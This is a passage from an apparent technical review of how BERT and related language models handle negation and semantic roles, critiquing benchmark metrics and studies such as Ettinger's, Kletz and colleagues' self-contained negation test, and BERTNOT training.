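The drop in accuracy on the simple sets suggests that BERT's perfect score for naming categories depended partly on Ettinger's choice of 18 familiar nouns. It is not evidence about negation, because these sentences contain no "not". Part of the drop also comes from the answer key. The first 50 pairs of the GPT-3 set include "A book is a ___" three times, with "text", "creation" and "publication" as the expected words. All three are true, but a model's first answer can match only one of them.

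All four sizes of GPT-2 improved instead, from zero on both original sets to between 48.3 and 63.6 per cent on the template sentences. The reason is probably technical, since a model that can name the category of an obscure metal should be able to do so for at least one of 18 common nouns. Shivagunde and colleagues report that left-to-right models gained 27.6 points on average when the negation set grew, but this average depends on those zeros.

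The new sets separate some models better. The estimated power to separate the two best models rose to .72 on ROLE-1500, which is still below the usual minimum, and to 1.00 on the GPT-3 negation set. On the template set it was only .04, despite the 770 pairs, because the leading scores were so close (65.9 per cent for GPT-3 and 65.1 per cent for BERT-large). The figure of 1.00 is puzzling because the table shows GPT-3 at 63.3 per cent on that set and the runner-up, T5-xl, at 60.9 per cent, yet Shivagunde and colleagues put the smallest difference the set can reliably detect at about 15 points.

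### Is BERT more sensitive to "not" than it seemed?

The claim that BERT is more sensitive to negation rests on the answer-change rate:

| | Original set | Template set | GPT-3 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.7% | 53.5% | 35.9% |
| BERT-large | 33.3% | 53.5% | 40.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 50.0% | 64.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column covers the same sentences on which both sizes of BERT had a completion sensitivity of zero. The results are consistent because switching from one false word to another counts as an answer change.

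The following invented probabilities for a pair about pigeons show how the two measures can disagree:

| Word | A pigeon is a ___ | A pigeon is not a ___ |
|---|---|---|
| bird | .42 | .36 |
| pigeon | .38 | .40 |
| plant | .001 | .002 |

Adding "not" changes the top answer from "bird" to "pigeon", so the pair counts towards the answer-change rate. But "bird" is still 180 times as probable as "plant", so the negated sentence fails on completion sensitivity. The model has replaced one false answer with another because probabilities shifted by only a few hundredths.

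The answer-change rate can also miss an effect of negation. Suppose "pigeon" came first in both sentences, but "not" cut the probability of "bird" from .36 to .01 and raised that of "plant" from .001 to .03. The rate would record no effect, even though the model would now favour the true word over the false one. BERT is prone to this problem because it often repeats the subject noun as its top answer, which can hide changes lower in the list.

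Shivagunde and colleagues say they chose the new measure because they had no N400 or cloze data for the extended sets. But Ettinger's negation score needs only one true word and one false word for the negated sentence, and the new pairs supply both. For instance, "A boat is a vehicle" and "A boat is not a mammal" would allow a comparison of "vehicle" and "mammal" after "A boat is not a". Shivagunde and colleagues do not report this comparison, so Ettinger's result of zero remains untested on the larger sets.

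Another difficulty is that the article before the blank sometimes changes along with the negation. This happens in 13 of the first 50 pairs in the GPT-3 set, as in "A cat is an animal" and "A cat is not a machine". Changing "an" to "a" is usually enough to replace BERT's first answer, as in Ettinger's hammer sentences. If the test used the pairs as published, and if the article changes equally often in the rest of the set, this could account for well over half of BERT-large's changes there. The problem affects fewer pairs in the template set, 9 of the first 50. It may also affect the original set, where a hammer is "a tool" but not "an insect", so it can't fully explain the rise.

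The baseline for the comparison is also uncertain. Shivagunde and colleagues credit their figures for the original set to Lialin and colleagues, but the figures in the two papers differ. For RoBERTa-large, the answer-change rate is 33 per cent in the earlier paper and 50 per cent in the later one. For ALBERT-v1-xlarge, it is 5.5 per cent (1 of 18 pairs) in the earlier paper and 55.6 per cent (10 of 18) in the later one.

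The larger sets support the narrower claim that BERT's first answer often changes when a sentence is negated. Kassner and Schütze had already found this on most of their sources. Knowing how often the answer changes after a harmless addition such as "usually" would help show whether the meaning of "not" causes the change.

In another test from the paper by Lialin and colleagues, the model must choose between "not" and "really" in sentences such as "It was ___ a fracture, it was really a break". This avoids both the open-ended blank and the answer-change rate. BERT-base chose correctly 53.8 per cent of the time, BERT-large 51 per cent and RoBERTa-large 74.4 per cent. Always giving the more common answer would score 50.2 per cent. The task isn't equivalent to Ettinger's, because the model has to supply the negation instead of responding to it, but the results are further evidence that BERT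 handles negation poorly. RoBERTa's score suggests that a masked model can do better.

### When people miss the expected word

To check the new sets, Shivagunde and colleagues gave 100 random sentences from each to two people, who completed each sentence with one word. The table compares their average accuracy with the models' first answers:

| | People | BERT-large | Best model | Agreement between the two people |
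|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template negation set | 58.5% | 34.2% | 39.7% | .50 |
| GPT-3 negation set | 45.5% | 22.8% | 39.7% | .45 |
| ROLE-1500 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 12.2% | .07 |

(The negation sets again use affirmative sentences only.)

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people's kappa on the role sentences was .07, so they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

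Low exact-word accuracy on sentences like these mostly reflects how many verbs could reasonably complete them. In one pair from the sample prompt, the expected ending for "The teacher lectured which class the student had ___" is "left". Someone who writes "joined" or "missed" has understood the roles just as well but scores zero. The 10 per cent is therefore no evidence that people don't know who did what to whom, and ALBERT's 12.2 per cent doesn't show that it understands roles better than they do.

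The change from ROLE-88 to ROLE-1500 made this problem worse, because the expected verb was no longer the one people supplied most often but the one GPT-3 wrote. BERT-large's fall from 37.5 to 21.5 per cent may therefore come largely from a less predictable answer key. Lialin and colleagues had already noticed the general problem on Ettinger's common-sense set, where 79.4 per cent of T5-xl's predictions were plausible and grammatical but its top-five accuracy was only 58.8 per cent. One item in that set requires knowing that Eeyore is a donkey, and only one of the four researchers completed it correctly.

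Completion sensitivity avoids this problem because it doesn't require a model to pick one verb out of many suitable ones. Shivagunde and colleagues say they couldn't compute it for ROLE-1500 because some pairs had the same expected verb in both contexts, but they could have left those pairs out. Without sensitivity scores, the larger set neither confirms nor contradicts Ettinger's finding that BERT usually favours the right roles. The pairs with two animate participants that Kauf and colleagues used support the finding better.

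GPT-3 wrote all the sentences in ROLE-1500, yet when it was tested on them, the expected verb was among its top five words only 24.6 per cent of the time. This is less striking than Shivagunde and colleagues suggest, because writing a sentence and predicting its last word are different tasks. When GPT-3 wrote the sentences, it could choose any verb, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the results. In the test, it had to predict one particular verb without the example sentences that had guided its writing. Removing duplicates probably made this harder, since the sentences that GPT-3 wrote repeatedly were likely to be its most predictable ones.

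## Is "bird" a wrong answer to "A robin is not a ___"?

"A robin is not a bird" is false, so "bird" is a wrong answer if the task is to say something true about robins. But BERT learned to predict what people write, which includes some false sentences and omits most true ones. In all 18 of Ettinger's simple negated sentences, BERT ranked the false word above the true one. A critic could therefore accept this result and still deny that it shows BERT has any trouble with "not".

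### Thousands of true words

Only a few nouns make "A robin is a ___" true, while almost any noun makes "A robin is not a ___" true. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, point out that this difference puts a model at a disadvantage when researchers look only at its first answer. In an invented example, a model gives "bird" a probability of .03 after "A robin is not a" and divides the other .97 equally among 3,000 nouns that make the sentence true. Each of those nouns gets about .0003, so "bird" is the model's first answer even though the true completions have a total probability of .97.

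Ettinger's comparison of "bird" with "tree" has the same weakness. In this example, "bird" would be about 90 times as likely as "tree", because "bird" is the one obvious false word and "tree" is one of thousands of true ones.

This defence works only if the false word has a low probability. BERT-large gave "dog" a probability of about .82 after "A beagle is not a type of" and "fly" about .74 after "Birds cannot", which left at most about .18 and .26 for all the true words combined.

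An open-ended blank is therefore not a defect in itself. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a test item fails if it is unclear what the sentence denies or if the negation covers only part of the original statement, but not because it has many valid answers. Researchers can still count false answers without deciding which true answer is best.

### What people bother to deny

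"A robin is not a tree" sounds odd because people normally deny only what somebody might believe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes as the prototypical use of negation. What people deny also tends to be close to the truth. In *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) point out that "This is not a dog, it is a screwdriver" is logically as good as "This is not a dog, it is a wolf", but much stranger. They also describe a dispute among psychologists about whether "The whale is not a fish" is easier to understand than "The whale is not a motorcycle", because people might confuse whales with fish, or harder, because a whale differs less obviously from a fish. In later experiments, similarity made negations easier to understand, which supports the first theory.

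By this standard, "tree" is a poor answer, but "bird" isn't a natural one either, since few people who know what a robin is would deny that it is a bird. "Sparrow" is more natural because it makes the sentence true and tells people something they might need to be told.

The critic has to explain why "bird" might still be common by pointing to situations in which people write false sentences. In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) list several for "Birds cannot fly": a loose remark about ostriches, an option in a multiple-choice exam, a claim that the next speaker rejects, or a line in a story. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is true, but they suggest that people may have fewer occasions to say it. For left-to-right models, "bird" is also plausible because the robin sentence could continue as "A robin is not a bird of prey". Ettinger's full stop after the blank mostly rules out this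 continuation for BERT.

### Likelihood and truth

A perfect predictor of text could fail the test, as some more invented numbers show. Suppose nine out of ten people who write "A robin is not a ___" are sincere and know what a robin is, while the tenth is writing a quiz, telling a joke or quoting somebody's mistake. Suppose also that all the words in the last row make the sentence true.

| Word | Sincere writers (90%) | Quizzes, jokes and quoted mistakes (10%) | All text | Is the sentence true? |
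|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | .200 | .020 | .182 | yes |
| bird | 0 | .400 | .040 | no |
| tree | .001 | .001 | .001 | yes |
| all other words | .799 | .579 | .777 | yes |

A model that predicted this text perfectly would give "bird" 40 times the probability of "tree", so it would fail Ettinger's comparison. Its ranking would still be correct as a prediction, and 96 per cent of its probability would be on true completions.

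Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use separate symbols for the two quantities. If $w$ is a state of the world as a writer believes it to be, the probability of finding a sentence $z$ in text is

$$p(z) = \sum_w p(w)\,p(z \mid w)$$

while the probability that $z$ is true is

$$p([\![z]\!]) = \sum_{w:\ z \text{ is true in } w} p(w)$$

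The first depends on what writers choose to say, and the second doesn't. A language model learns to estimate the first.

Merrill and colleagues begin with a deliberately unrealistic writer, who picks with equal probability from all the sentences the writer believes to be true. If everyone wrote like this, "A robin is not a tree" would be more common than "A robin is not a bird", because more people believe it. Ettinger's comparison would then be a fair test of a text predictor. But real writers try to be informative, so they rarely mention that robins aren't trees.

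Text can still contain information about meaning if writers aim to be informative and brief. Under that assumption, Merrill and colleagues prove that a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{END})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{END})}$$

Here $xy$ is a text in which $y$ follows $x$, and END means that the writer stops. If $x$ entails $y$, adding $y$ after $x$ tells the reader nothing new, and neither does repeating $y$. The proof applies to an ideal model, and for ten-word sentences, estimating the probabilities by counting would take about $10^{17}$ sentences. But the proof shows that a sentence's meaning can affect the probability of the next sentence even when true sentences are not more common than false ones.

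The argument from likelihood is harder to apply to BERT's actual answers. In the invented example, the most probable word is "sparrow", but BERT-large's first answer was "robin". To defend that answer in the same way, a critic would have to claim that people write "A robin is not a robin" more often than any true alternative. BERT-large's first answers for the daisy and the hammer were similar contradictions.

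The argument is also too flexible without data. If quizzes, jokes and mistakes made up half of the text in the table instead of a tenth, "bird" would rise to .20 and "sparrow" would fall to .11, so the best prediction would put a false answer first. Gubelmann and Handschuh show that a good predictor could give false answers, but they don't count how often people write such sentences, so they haven't shown that BERT's false answers are good predictions.

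### Jessica doesn't like to sail

Gubelmann and Handschuh added a sentence that determines which answer is wrong. One of their items is "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___". Many verbs would fit, but "sail" would contradict the first sentence. Knowing facts about architects doesn't help, and the reader doesn't have to imagine a situation where the negation would make sense.

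The test measured how often a model's first answer repeated the verb from the first sentence. After a negated first sentence, every repetition is an error. After a positive one, such as "Jessica is an architect who tries to sail as often as possible", repeating the verb is acceptable but not required. A model that is sensitive to negation should therefore repeat the verb less often after a negated sentence.

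To make the test difficult, they chose verbs that each model already tended to predict. They had the model complete "Jessica is an architect and she likes to ___" and used its most probable answer, or one ranked about 50th, 100th or 200th. With 100 female and 100 male names, 91 professions and 43 templates, they produced about 12 million sentences.

Their best model was a RoBERTa-large that they had trained further on over 300,000 Wikipedia sentences containing negation. It repeated the verb in about 8 per cent of the negated items and 52 per cent of the positive ones. All but two of the models without this extra training also repeated the verb less often after negation. The exceptions were DistilBERT and XLNet, whose answers were often just punctuation.

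The 8 per cent is an average over verbs that the model had ranked first and verbs it had ranked about 50th. The error rate was almost 14 per cent for the top-ranked verbs and under 3 per cent for the others. For a version of BERT-large with the same extra training, the rates were almost 40 per cent and about 2 per cent. The low error rate therefore comes partly from verbs that the models were unlikely to predict anyway.

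Another experiment tested whether RoBERTa simply avoided repeating verbs it had just read. When the second sentence was about somebody else ("Unlike Peter, Cleopatra does like to ___"), both versions of RoBERTa repeated the verb about 86 per cent of the time. The repetition is sensible, because Peter's dislike of sailing doesn't stop Cleopatra from enjoying it. When an irrelevant sentence ("Today is Tuesday and the Sun is shining") came between the two sentences, the best model's error rate rose to 30 per cent.

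Gubelmann and Handschuh conclude that models did poorly in earlier tests because they struggled to work out the context of isolated sentences, rather than because they struggled to understand negation. They accept that there may be other explanations. Kletz and colleagues mention one, that BERT's stored association between "robin" and "bird" may be strong enough to override the "not". The sailing test supplies context and doesn't require factual knowledge, so the better results on it can't show whether missing context or reliance on factual knowledge caused the earlier problem.

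### What the replication found

Gubelmann and Handschuh's positive and negated items differed in more than the negation. The positive first sentence used "tries to" instead of "likes to", and the second sentence often contained different additions, such as "really", "does", "so" or "however". When Kletz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, they removed "so" and "however" and gave both kinds of item the same second sentence. They also kept only the verbs that the model had ranked first. The table shows how often each model repeated the verb:

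| Second sentence | RoBERTa-large, positive | RoBERTa-large, negated | BERT-large, positive | BERT-large, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to ___ | 44.2% | 27.3% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| She does like to ___ | 31.8% | 25.1% | 91.8% | 58.3% |
| She really likes to ___ | 94.1% | 25.3% | 99.6% | 73.6% |
| She really does like to ___ | 99.8% | 55.9% | 100% | 96.3% |

Both models repeated the verb less often after negation in every row, so the direction of the original result holds. But small changes in wording had a large effect. BERT-large repeated the negated verb in 3.3 per cent of the negated items that ended "She likes to" and in 96.3 per cent of those that ended "She really does like to", although the first sentence was equally negative in both.

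In the original templates, the second sentence included "really" after a positive sentence but not after a negated one. For BERT-large, comparing "really likes to" after a positive sentence with "likes to" after a negated one gives a difference of 96.3 percentage points. When the second sentence is the same in both cases, the difference is at most 33.5 points.

The positive items also reveal a flaw in the scoring. With "does", RoBERTa-large repeated the verb in only 31.8 per cent of the positive items. In the rest it preferred a different verb, even though nothing ruled the original one out. In one item, Maria is a doctor who tries to "pad" as often as possible, and the model answered "teach". In the negative version, where Maria didn't like to pad, it answered "follow". The original scoring counts "follow" as a success with negation, although the model avoided "pad" in the positive version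 too.

### The Self-Contained Neg Test

Kletz and colleagues designed a new test to fix these problems. It uses two short sentences, each of which can be positive or negative. The first is "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke" or "Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke". The second is "She is happy to ___" or "She isn't happy to ___". Repeating "smoke" in the blank is natural if both sentences are positive or both are negative. If only one is negative, the researchers treat the repetition as a contradiction.

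For each model, the researchers kept only the combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model repeated the verb when both sentences were positive. Both sizes of BERT predicted "smoke" in the positive version of the example, so it stayed in their tests. RoBERTa-base predicted "dance" and RoBERTa-large predicted "chat", so neither was tested on the negated versions of that example. The researchers tried 597 verbs for BERT and 106 for RoBERTa, and kept at most 20 for each of the 18,200 name-profession pairs. This left about 108,000 combinations for RoBERTa-large and over 360,000 for each of the other models.

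Every model therefore starts from a repetition rate of 100 per cent, so changing the sentence can only lower it. If a model gave "smoke" only a slightly higher probability than "dance", almost any extra word might change its answer. To measure this effect, Kletz and colleagues added "very" to the positive version ("She is very happy to ___"), which gives no reason to drop the verb. The version with two negations is another control, because a model that dropped the verb whenever a sentence contained a negation would wrongly drop it there too.

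The table shows how far the repetition rate fell from 100 per cent. A good model would have high numbers in the first two rows and low numbers in the last two:

| Change to the two positive sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second sentence is negated | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Only the first sentence is negated | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
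| Both sentences are negated | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "Very" is added to the second sentence | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

Negation has almost no effect on BERT-base's predictions here. The model gave the forbidden verb as its first answer for over 96 per cent of items in each of the first two rows. Adding "very", however, changed a quarter of its answers.

Having an extra word before "happy" could explain most of why BERT-large seems to do much better when the second sentence is negated. Negating that sentence produced a fall of 44.7 points, but adding "very" produced a fall of 42.9. When the negation was in the first sentence, away from the blank, the fall was only 16.5 points.

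RoBERTa-base has one good result, for a negated first sentence, but its fall for a negated second sentence is close to the result for "very". (The text of the paper gives lower figures than its table for this model, but the pattern is the same.)

RoBERTa-large is the only model with large falls in both of the first two rows and a clearly smaller one for "very". It still repeated the forbidden verb in 35.3 per cent of the items with a negated second sentence and 17.2 per cent of those with a negated first sentence. It also dropped the verb in 43.5 per cent of the items with two negations, where "smoke" would have been natural. Other verbs are possible there, so these aren't all mistakes, but it happens often enough that the model seems to react partly to the presence of a negation instead of combining both negations.

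The test is less logically strict than the robin sentences. "She is happy to" can mean that she is willing to, and people are sometimes willing to do things they don't like. A few repetitions may therefore be defensible, but this can't explain BERT-base's near-total failure to respond to either negation.

### Two people with different habits

BERT-large's results contain one more apparent sign of understanding. When the second sentence was negated, the model's repetition rate was 55.3 per cent if the first sentence was positive and 90.3 per cent if the first was also negated. The word "very" can't explain this difference, because it appears in neither version. BERT-large might have recognised that two negations agree with each other, or it might have learned that similar-looking sentences tend to contain the same words.

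A further control helps to decide between these explanations. Kletz and colleagues replaced the pronoun with a name, either the one from the first sentence or a new one. If Joyce likes to smoke, nothing follows about Janet, so negating one of the sentences no longer makes the verb a contradiction. A model that understands this should respond strongly to negation only when the names match. The researchers selected new items for each condition, and the table again shows the fall from 100 per cent (the different names are of the same gender):

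| Change | BERT-large, same name | BERT-large, different name | RoBERTa-large, same name | RoBERTa-large, different name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second sentence is negated | 41.1 | 47.9 | 28.9 | 11.7 |
| Only the first sentence is negated | 5.8 | 6.4 | 64.1 | 1.9 |
| Both sentences are negated | 2.9 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| "Very" is added | 38.5 | 44.8 | 17.3 | 9.4 |

BERT-large gave almost the same results whether the sentences were about one person or two. It still seemed to match one negation with another when the names differed (a fall of 47.9 points with one negation and 7.3 with two), although Joyce's habits have no bearing on Janet's. This favours the explanation based on similar-looking sentences.

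RoBERTa-large, by contrast, repeated the verb far less often after a negated first sentence when both sentences named the same person. Its repetition rate fell by 64.1 points in that condition, but by only 1.9 points when the sentences named different people. The negation affected its answer mainly where it was relevant. This is better evidence of understanding than a low error rate, because a habit of avoiding any verb that followed "doesn't" would lower the rate in both conditions.

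RoBERTa-base did poorly even when the names matched, with falls of 3.9 and 12.6 points for the two single negations. It may have treated the repeated name as a second person, or it may have failed to use the negation. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Turning "buy" into "not buy"

The same researchers later looked for negation inside BERT-large (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2025, *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*). Instead of the two-sentence test, they used pairs such as "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car" and compared BERT's vectors for "buy". A small classifier used the vector to identify whether the verb was negated, with about 96 per cent accuracy, so BERT-large does record the negation.

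They then trained a second small network, the Negator, to turn the vector of an affirmative verb into the vector that BERT would have produced under negation. For verbs the Negator had not seen in training, BERT's output layer gave the same first answer for the converted vector as for the real negated one in 81.5 per cent of cases. However, the converted vectors were less similar to the real negated ones than the original affirmative vectors were. The converted vectors scored .79 and the affirmative ones .96, on a scale where identical directions score 1.

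When the Negator was applied to negated verbs, the classifier labelled nearly all of the resulting vectors as negated, as if the Negator had pushed them further in that direction. If it had learned to reverse a sentence's polarity, the vectors should have become affirmative. Kletz and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's vectors represent negation incompletely. But the Negator was never given negated verbs as inputs during training, so the result may reflect that training and not BERT.

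Finally, they retrained the Negator on vectors for the blank and tried to use it to improve BERT's answers on a rebuilt version of negated LAMA. For 57.7 per cent of the T-REx facts, BERT-large's first answer to the negated sentence was the correct answer to the original sentence, which usually made it false. Applying the Negator once reduced this to 54.5 per cent, and applying it five times reduced it to 19.8 per cent. But repeated application damaged the predictions in other ways. After five applications, the answer to "Birds cannot ___" changed from "fly" to "property".

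### How much of the zero survives?

Ettinger's score of zero doesn't measure how often BERT misunderstands "not", because a perfect predictor of text could also prefer "bird" to "tree". The size of that preference would depend on how often people write jokes, quizzes and mistakes about robins. Her comparison is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that BERT misunderstands "not".

Her conclusion about BERT is better supported than the comparison itself, because BERT also fails on tests that don't involve robins or the oddity of denying that they are birds. Even when the context makes clear which answer is wrong, BERT-base gives that answer almost every time. BERT-large changes its answer more often, but it responds in much the same way to "very", and whether the two sentences are about the same person makes little difference.

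However, the two-sentence test is also biased, because the forbidden verb is already in the context and the selection keeps only items in which the model copies it. Repetition therefore strongly favors "smoke", much as the association with "robin" favors "bird". Since BERT-large's vectors do record whether a verb is negated, the evidence better fits a model in which "not" has too little influence to overcome such an advantage than one that doesn't register the word at all.

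The finding doesn't extend to every masked language model. RoBERTa-large's answers depend on both the negation and the person it applies to. It still gives the forbidden answer on between a sixth and just over a third of the items, which is far less often than BERT-base but still means it hasn't fully mastered negation.

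## Why does masked training leave negation weak?

A likely reason "not" has so little influence on BERT's answers is that masked training rarely requires a model to use it. "Not" is a common word, but few masked words depend on it, and a model can predict most of the others by learning which words tend to occur together.

### What ignoring "not" costs

Suppose a model predicts text perfectly, except that it treats every negated context as if the "not" were missing. In a negated context $c$, let $p(w \mid c)$ be the true probability of word $w$, and let $q(w \mid c)$ be its probability without the "not". Since the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the hidden word's probability, a perfect model's average penalty in that context would be $-\sum_w p \ln p$, while this model's is $-\sum_w p \ln q$. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions:

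$$D(c) = \sum_w p(w \mid c)\,\ln\frac{p(w \mid c)}{q(w \mid c)}$$

The divergence is zero if "not" makes no difference to the blank, and it grows as the two predictions move apart. If $f$ is the share of all blanks that fall in negated contexts, and $\bar{D}$ is the average divergence over those blanks, then ignoring "not" raises the average training penalty by

$$\Delta L = f\,\bar{D}$$

The share $f$ isn't especially small. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) reports that between 22.6 and 29.9 per cent of sentences in reviews, conversations and books contain a negation. That count includes prefixes and suffixes, as in "impossible" and "careless", and verbs such as "deny". *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) reports a range of 9.6 to 20 per cent for sentences in machine-translation tests.

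But the average divergence can be tiny, because a negation usually affects only a few of the words around it. In "The museum, which opened in 1998, doesn't charge for entry", the negation doesn't help predict "1998". The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In the soup sentence, "not" raises the probability of "good" from .25 to .40 and lowers that of "bad" from .15 to .05. In the robin sentence, it lowers the probability of "bird" from .60 to .04. The remaining words keep their relative proportions.

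| Kind of blank | Share of all blanks | Divergence | Added to the average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negation in the sentence | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| A negation that doesn't affect the blank | 22.9% | 0 | 0 |
| "The soup isn't very ___" | 2% | .085 | .0017 |
| "A robin is not a ___" | 0.1% | .73 | .0007 |

Ignoring "not" would raise the average penalty by about .0024, or about a sixth of one per cent if the penalty were otherwise 1.5. About 70 per cent of that increase comes from sentences like the one about soup. Sentences like the one about the robin add little because people seldom deny things that nobody believes. A model could therefore avoid most of the increase by learning that favourable words often follow "isn't very". It would then do well on Ettinger's natural sentences and badly on the robin sentence, as BERT-large did.

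The formula slightly overstates the pressure to learn negation. A model that couldn't detect "not" would do best by blending its affirmative and negated predictions, which would give a lower overall penalty than always using the affirmative one. But a small penalty isn't zero, and BERT's training is long. By this argument, a model should learn negation slowly or partially, rather than not at all. Researchers could replace the invented numbers with real ones by deleting "not" from ordinary text and measuring how much BERT's penalty on the other words rises.

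### Why word order matters more

Word order affects nearly every blank. In "The dog ___ the postman", the order shows that the missing word is probably a verb, which a jumbled list of the same words would not. If order mattered to 90 per cent of blanks, with an average divergence of .5, ignoring it would add .45 to the penalty, almost 200 times as much as ignoring "not" in the example above.

Most of that pressure concerns grammar, though, rather than who did what to whom. "Waitress" and "customer" suggest "served" in either order, and a model that predicts it both times will usually be right, because people mostly write about waitresses serving customers. So masked training should teach a model grammatical order well, but teach it less well to adjust the verb to the roles. BERT's results on the role-reversal tests fit this prediction.

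BERT can ignore the order of the entities in a fact when its training text gives no evidence that order matters. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT from scratch on statements made of artificial strings. Half of the 500 relations were symmetric, like "married", so every fact was also true in reverse. The other half appeared only in random facts, which gave no sign of whether the relations were symmetric. BERT treated these relations as symmetric too. After training on "A relation B", it completed "B relation ___" with "A" close to 100 per cent of the time.

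The researchers then added relations whose facts clearly weren't symmetric. BERT memorised these facts perfectly, but it recognised only 14.85 per cent of the unseen ones as non-symmetric. So some evidence about order was not enough for BERT to generalise. English supplies much more of this evidence, since most of its verbs are not symmetric.

### A corpus that is half negative

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handles negation poorly because negated sentences are much less common in its training text. To test this, they trained a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences.

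The corpus had 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, arranged in ten antonym pairs such as "good" and "bad". The subjects were divided into ten groups of 20, and the members of each group had the same properties. If a subject was good, both "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true. For 70 per cent of the subjects, the training text included all the true sentences. For each of the others, it included only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and BERT was tested on the missing half. After training on "x is good", for example, BERT had to complete "x is not ___" with "bad".

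Finally, they fine-tuned BERT, which means that they trained it further on a specific task. The task was to label whole sentences as true or false, and they made the false sentences by adding "not" to true ones or removing it. The table shows accuracy, which was the same for positive and negative sentences:

| | Sentences seen in training | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Masked training, filling the blank | 0.9 | 0.2 |
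| Fine-tuned, labelling true or false | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Rarity can't explain the score of 0.2, because half of the corpus was negative and BERT memorised the negative sentences as well as the positive ones. But BERT also scored 0.2 on new positive sentences, so it had trouble inferring any fact missing from its training text, not only negative ones. It could have found the answers without understanding negation, by copying them from other members of the same group, but it failed to do that too.

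The score is uncertain. The paper's appendix reports that test accuracy levelled off at around 0.5. Half of the adjectives are right for each blank, so that score would mean BERT was only guessing. A score of 0.2 would be worse than guessing. If the wrong answers behind it were adjectives, BERT would usually have repeated one that it had seen with the same subject in the opposite kind of sentence, as a model that ignored "not" would do.

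The perfect score after fine-tuning shows that the network can represent the difference between a true sentence and its false negation. The score doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because fine-tuning also supplied labeled false sentences, which masked training never did.

The corpus is also very different from English. It has a vocabulary of 349 tokens, and BERT went through it 2,000 times. It contains no arguments, corrections or contrasts such as "not good but bad" that might teach a model how "not" works. The experiment shows that BERT can fail even when negation is common, but not how much the rarity of negation contributes to the failure in ordinary text.

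### Learning opposites without learning "not"

The follow-up by Kassner and colleagues suggests that a different kind of rarity matters. They again used artificial strings, and included a rule linking facts such as "Jupiter is big" and "Jupiter is not small". BERT got 20.5 per cent of the unseen facts right when there were 1,000 attributes like "big" and "small", and 91 per cent when there were 125.

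With fewer attributes, each pair of opposites appears more often in a corpus of the same size, so BERT has more chances to learn that subjects described as "big" are also described as "not small". The frequency of each pair therefore limited BERT, rather than the frequency of "not".

The researchers tested whether BERT had learned anything more general by adding attributes that had no opposites and training it on random facts about them, some with "not" and some without. When they later inserted or removed the "not", BERT still predicted the same attribute in 38 per cent of cases, though it could apply the rule to attributes with opposites. They conclude that BERT can learn opposites from words that occur together without learning a general concept of negation.

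This would help explain why BERT does better on some English sentences than on others. "Easy" and "difficult" are opposites, so a model can learn which of them tends to follow "isn't very". "Bird" has no opposite, and word pairings would not lead a model from "A robin is a bird" to "A robin is not a tree".

### Is the objective itself the obstacle?

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that a model trained on strings of words can't obey the logic of negation. The probability that a statement is true and the probability that its negation is true must add up to 1, but the probabilities of the two *sentences* can't, because the total of 1 also has to cover every other possible sentence. They conclude that a model that chooses its answers from sentence probabilities must sometimes contradict itself.

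The two kinds of probability do differ, but this doesn't explain BERT's failure. The same argument applies equally to every language model that works this way, yet RoBERTa-large repeats the forbidden verb much less often than BERT-base. A model can also rank true words first without the two sentence probabilities adding up to 1.

Their remedy changes the model's output, not its training. They take the model's five most probable words for the affirmative sentence and replace each probability $p$ with $1 - p$. In their example, "The capital of France is ___" gives "Paris" .80, "Toulouse" .15 and "Marseille" .05. For the negated sentence, these become .20, .85 and .95, so "Marseille" ranks first. The new numbers add up to more than 1 because each is an estimate of how likely the completed sentence is to be true, not how likely the word is to come next.

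BERT-large originally gave the same first answer to both sentences in 30 of 51 pairs from Kassner and Schütze's data. The new rule reduced this to zero, which was guaranteed because the rule reverses the ranking. However, the rule doesn't guarantee a true answer. Birds can both fly and sing, so moving "fly" down the list could move "sing" to the top for "Birds cannot ___". The rule does show that a model's affirmative predictions can help complete negated sentences, provided that something else handles the "not".

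### Penalising the false word

Hosseini and colleagues changed the objective instead. Ordinary masked training never identifies a word that would make a sentence false. Their version of BERT-base, called BERTNOT, received this information from automatically negated Wikipedia sentences:

1. A program analysed the grammar of a sentence and added a negation. "Humans have a rational soul" became "Humans do not have a rational soul". A native speaker checked 100 of the results and judged 94 of them correct.
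2. The program hid a word in the negated sentence, such as "soul", and put the original sentence in front of it as a reference. The original sentence needn't be true in the real world, since it is enough that the negated one contradicts it.
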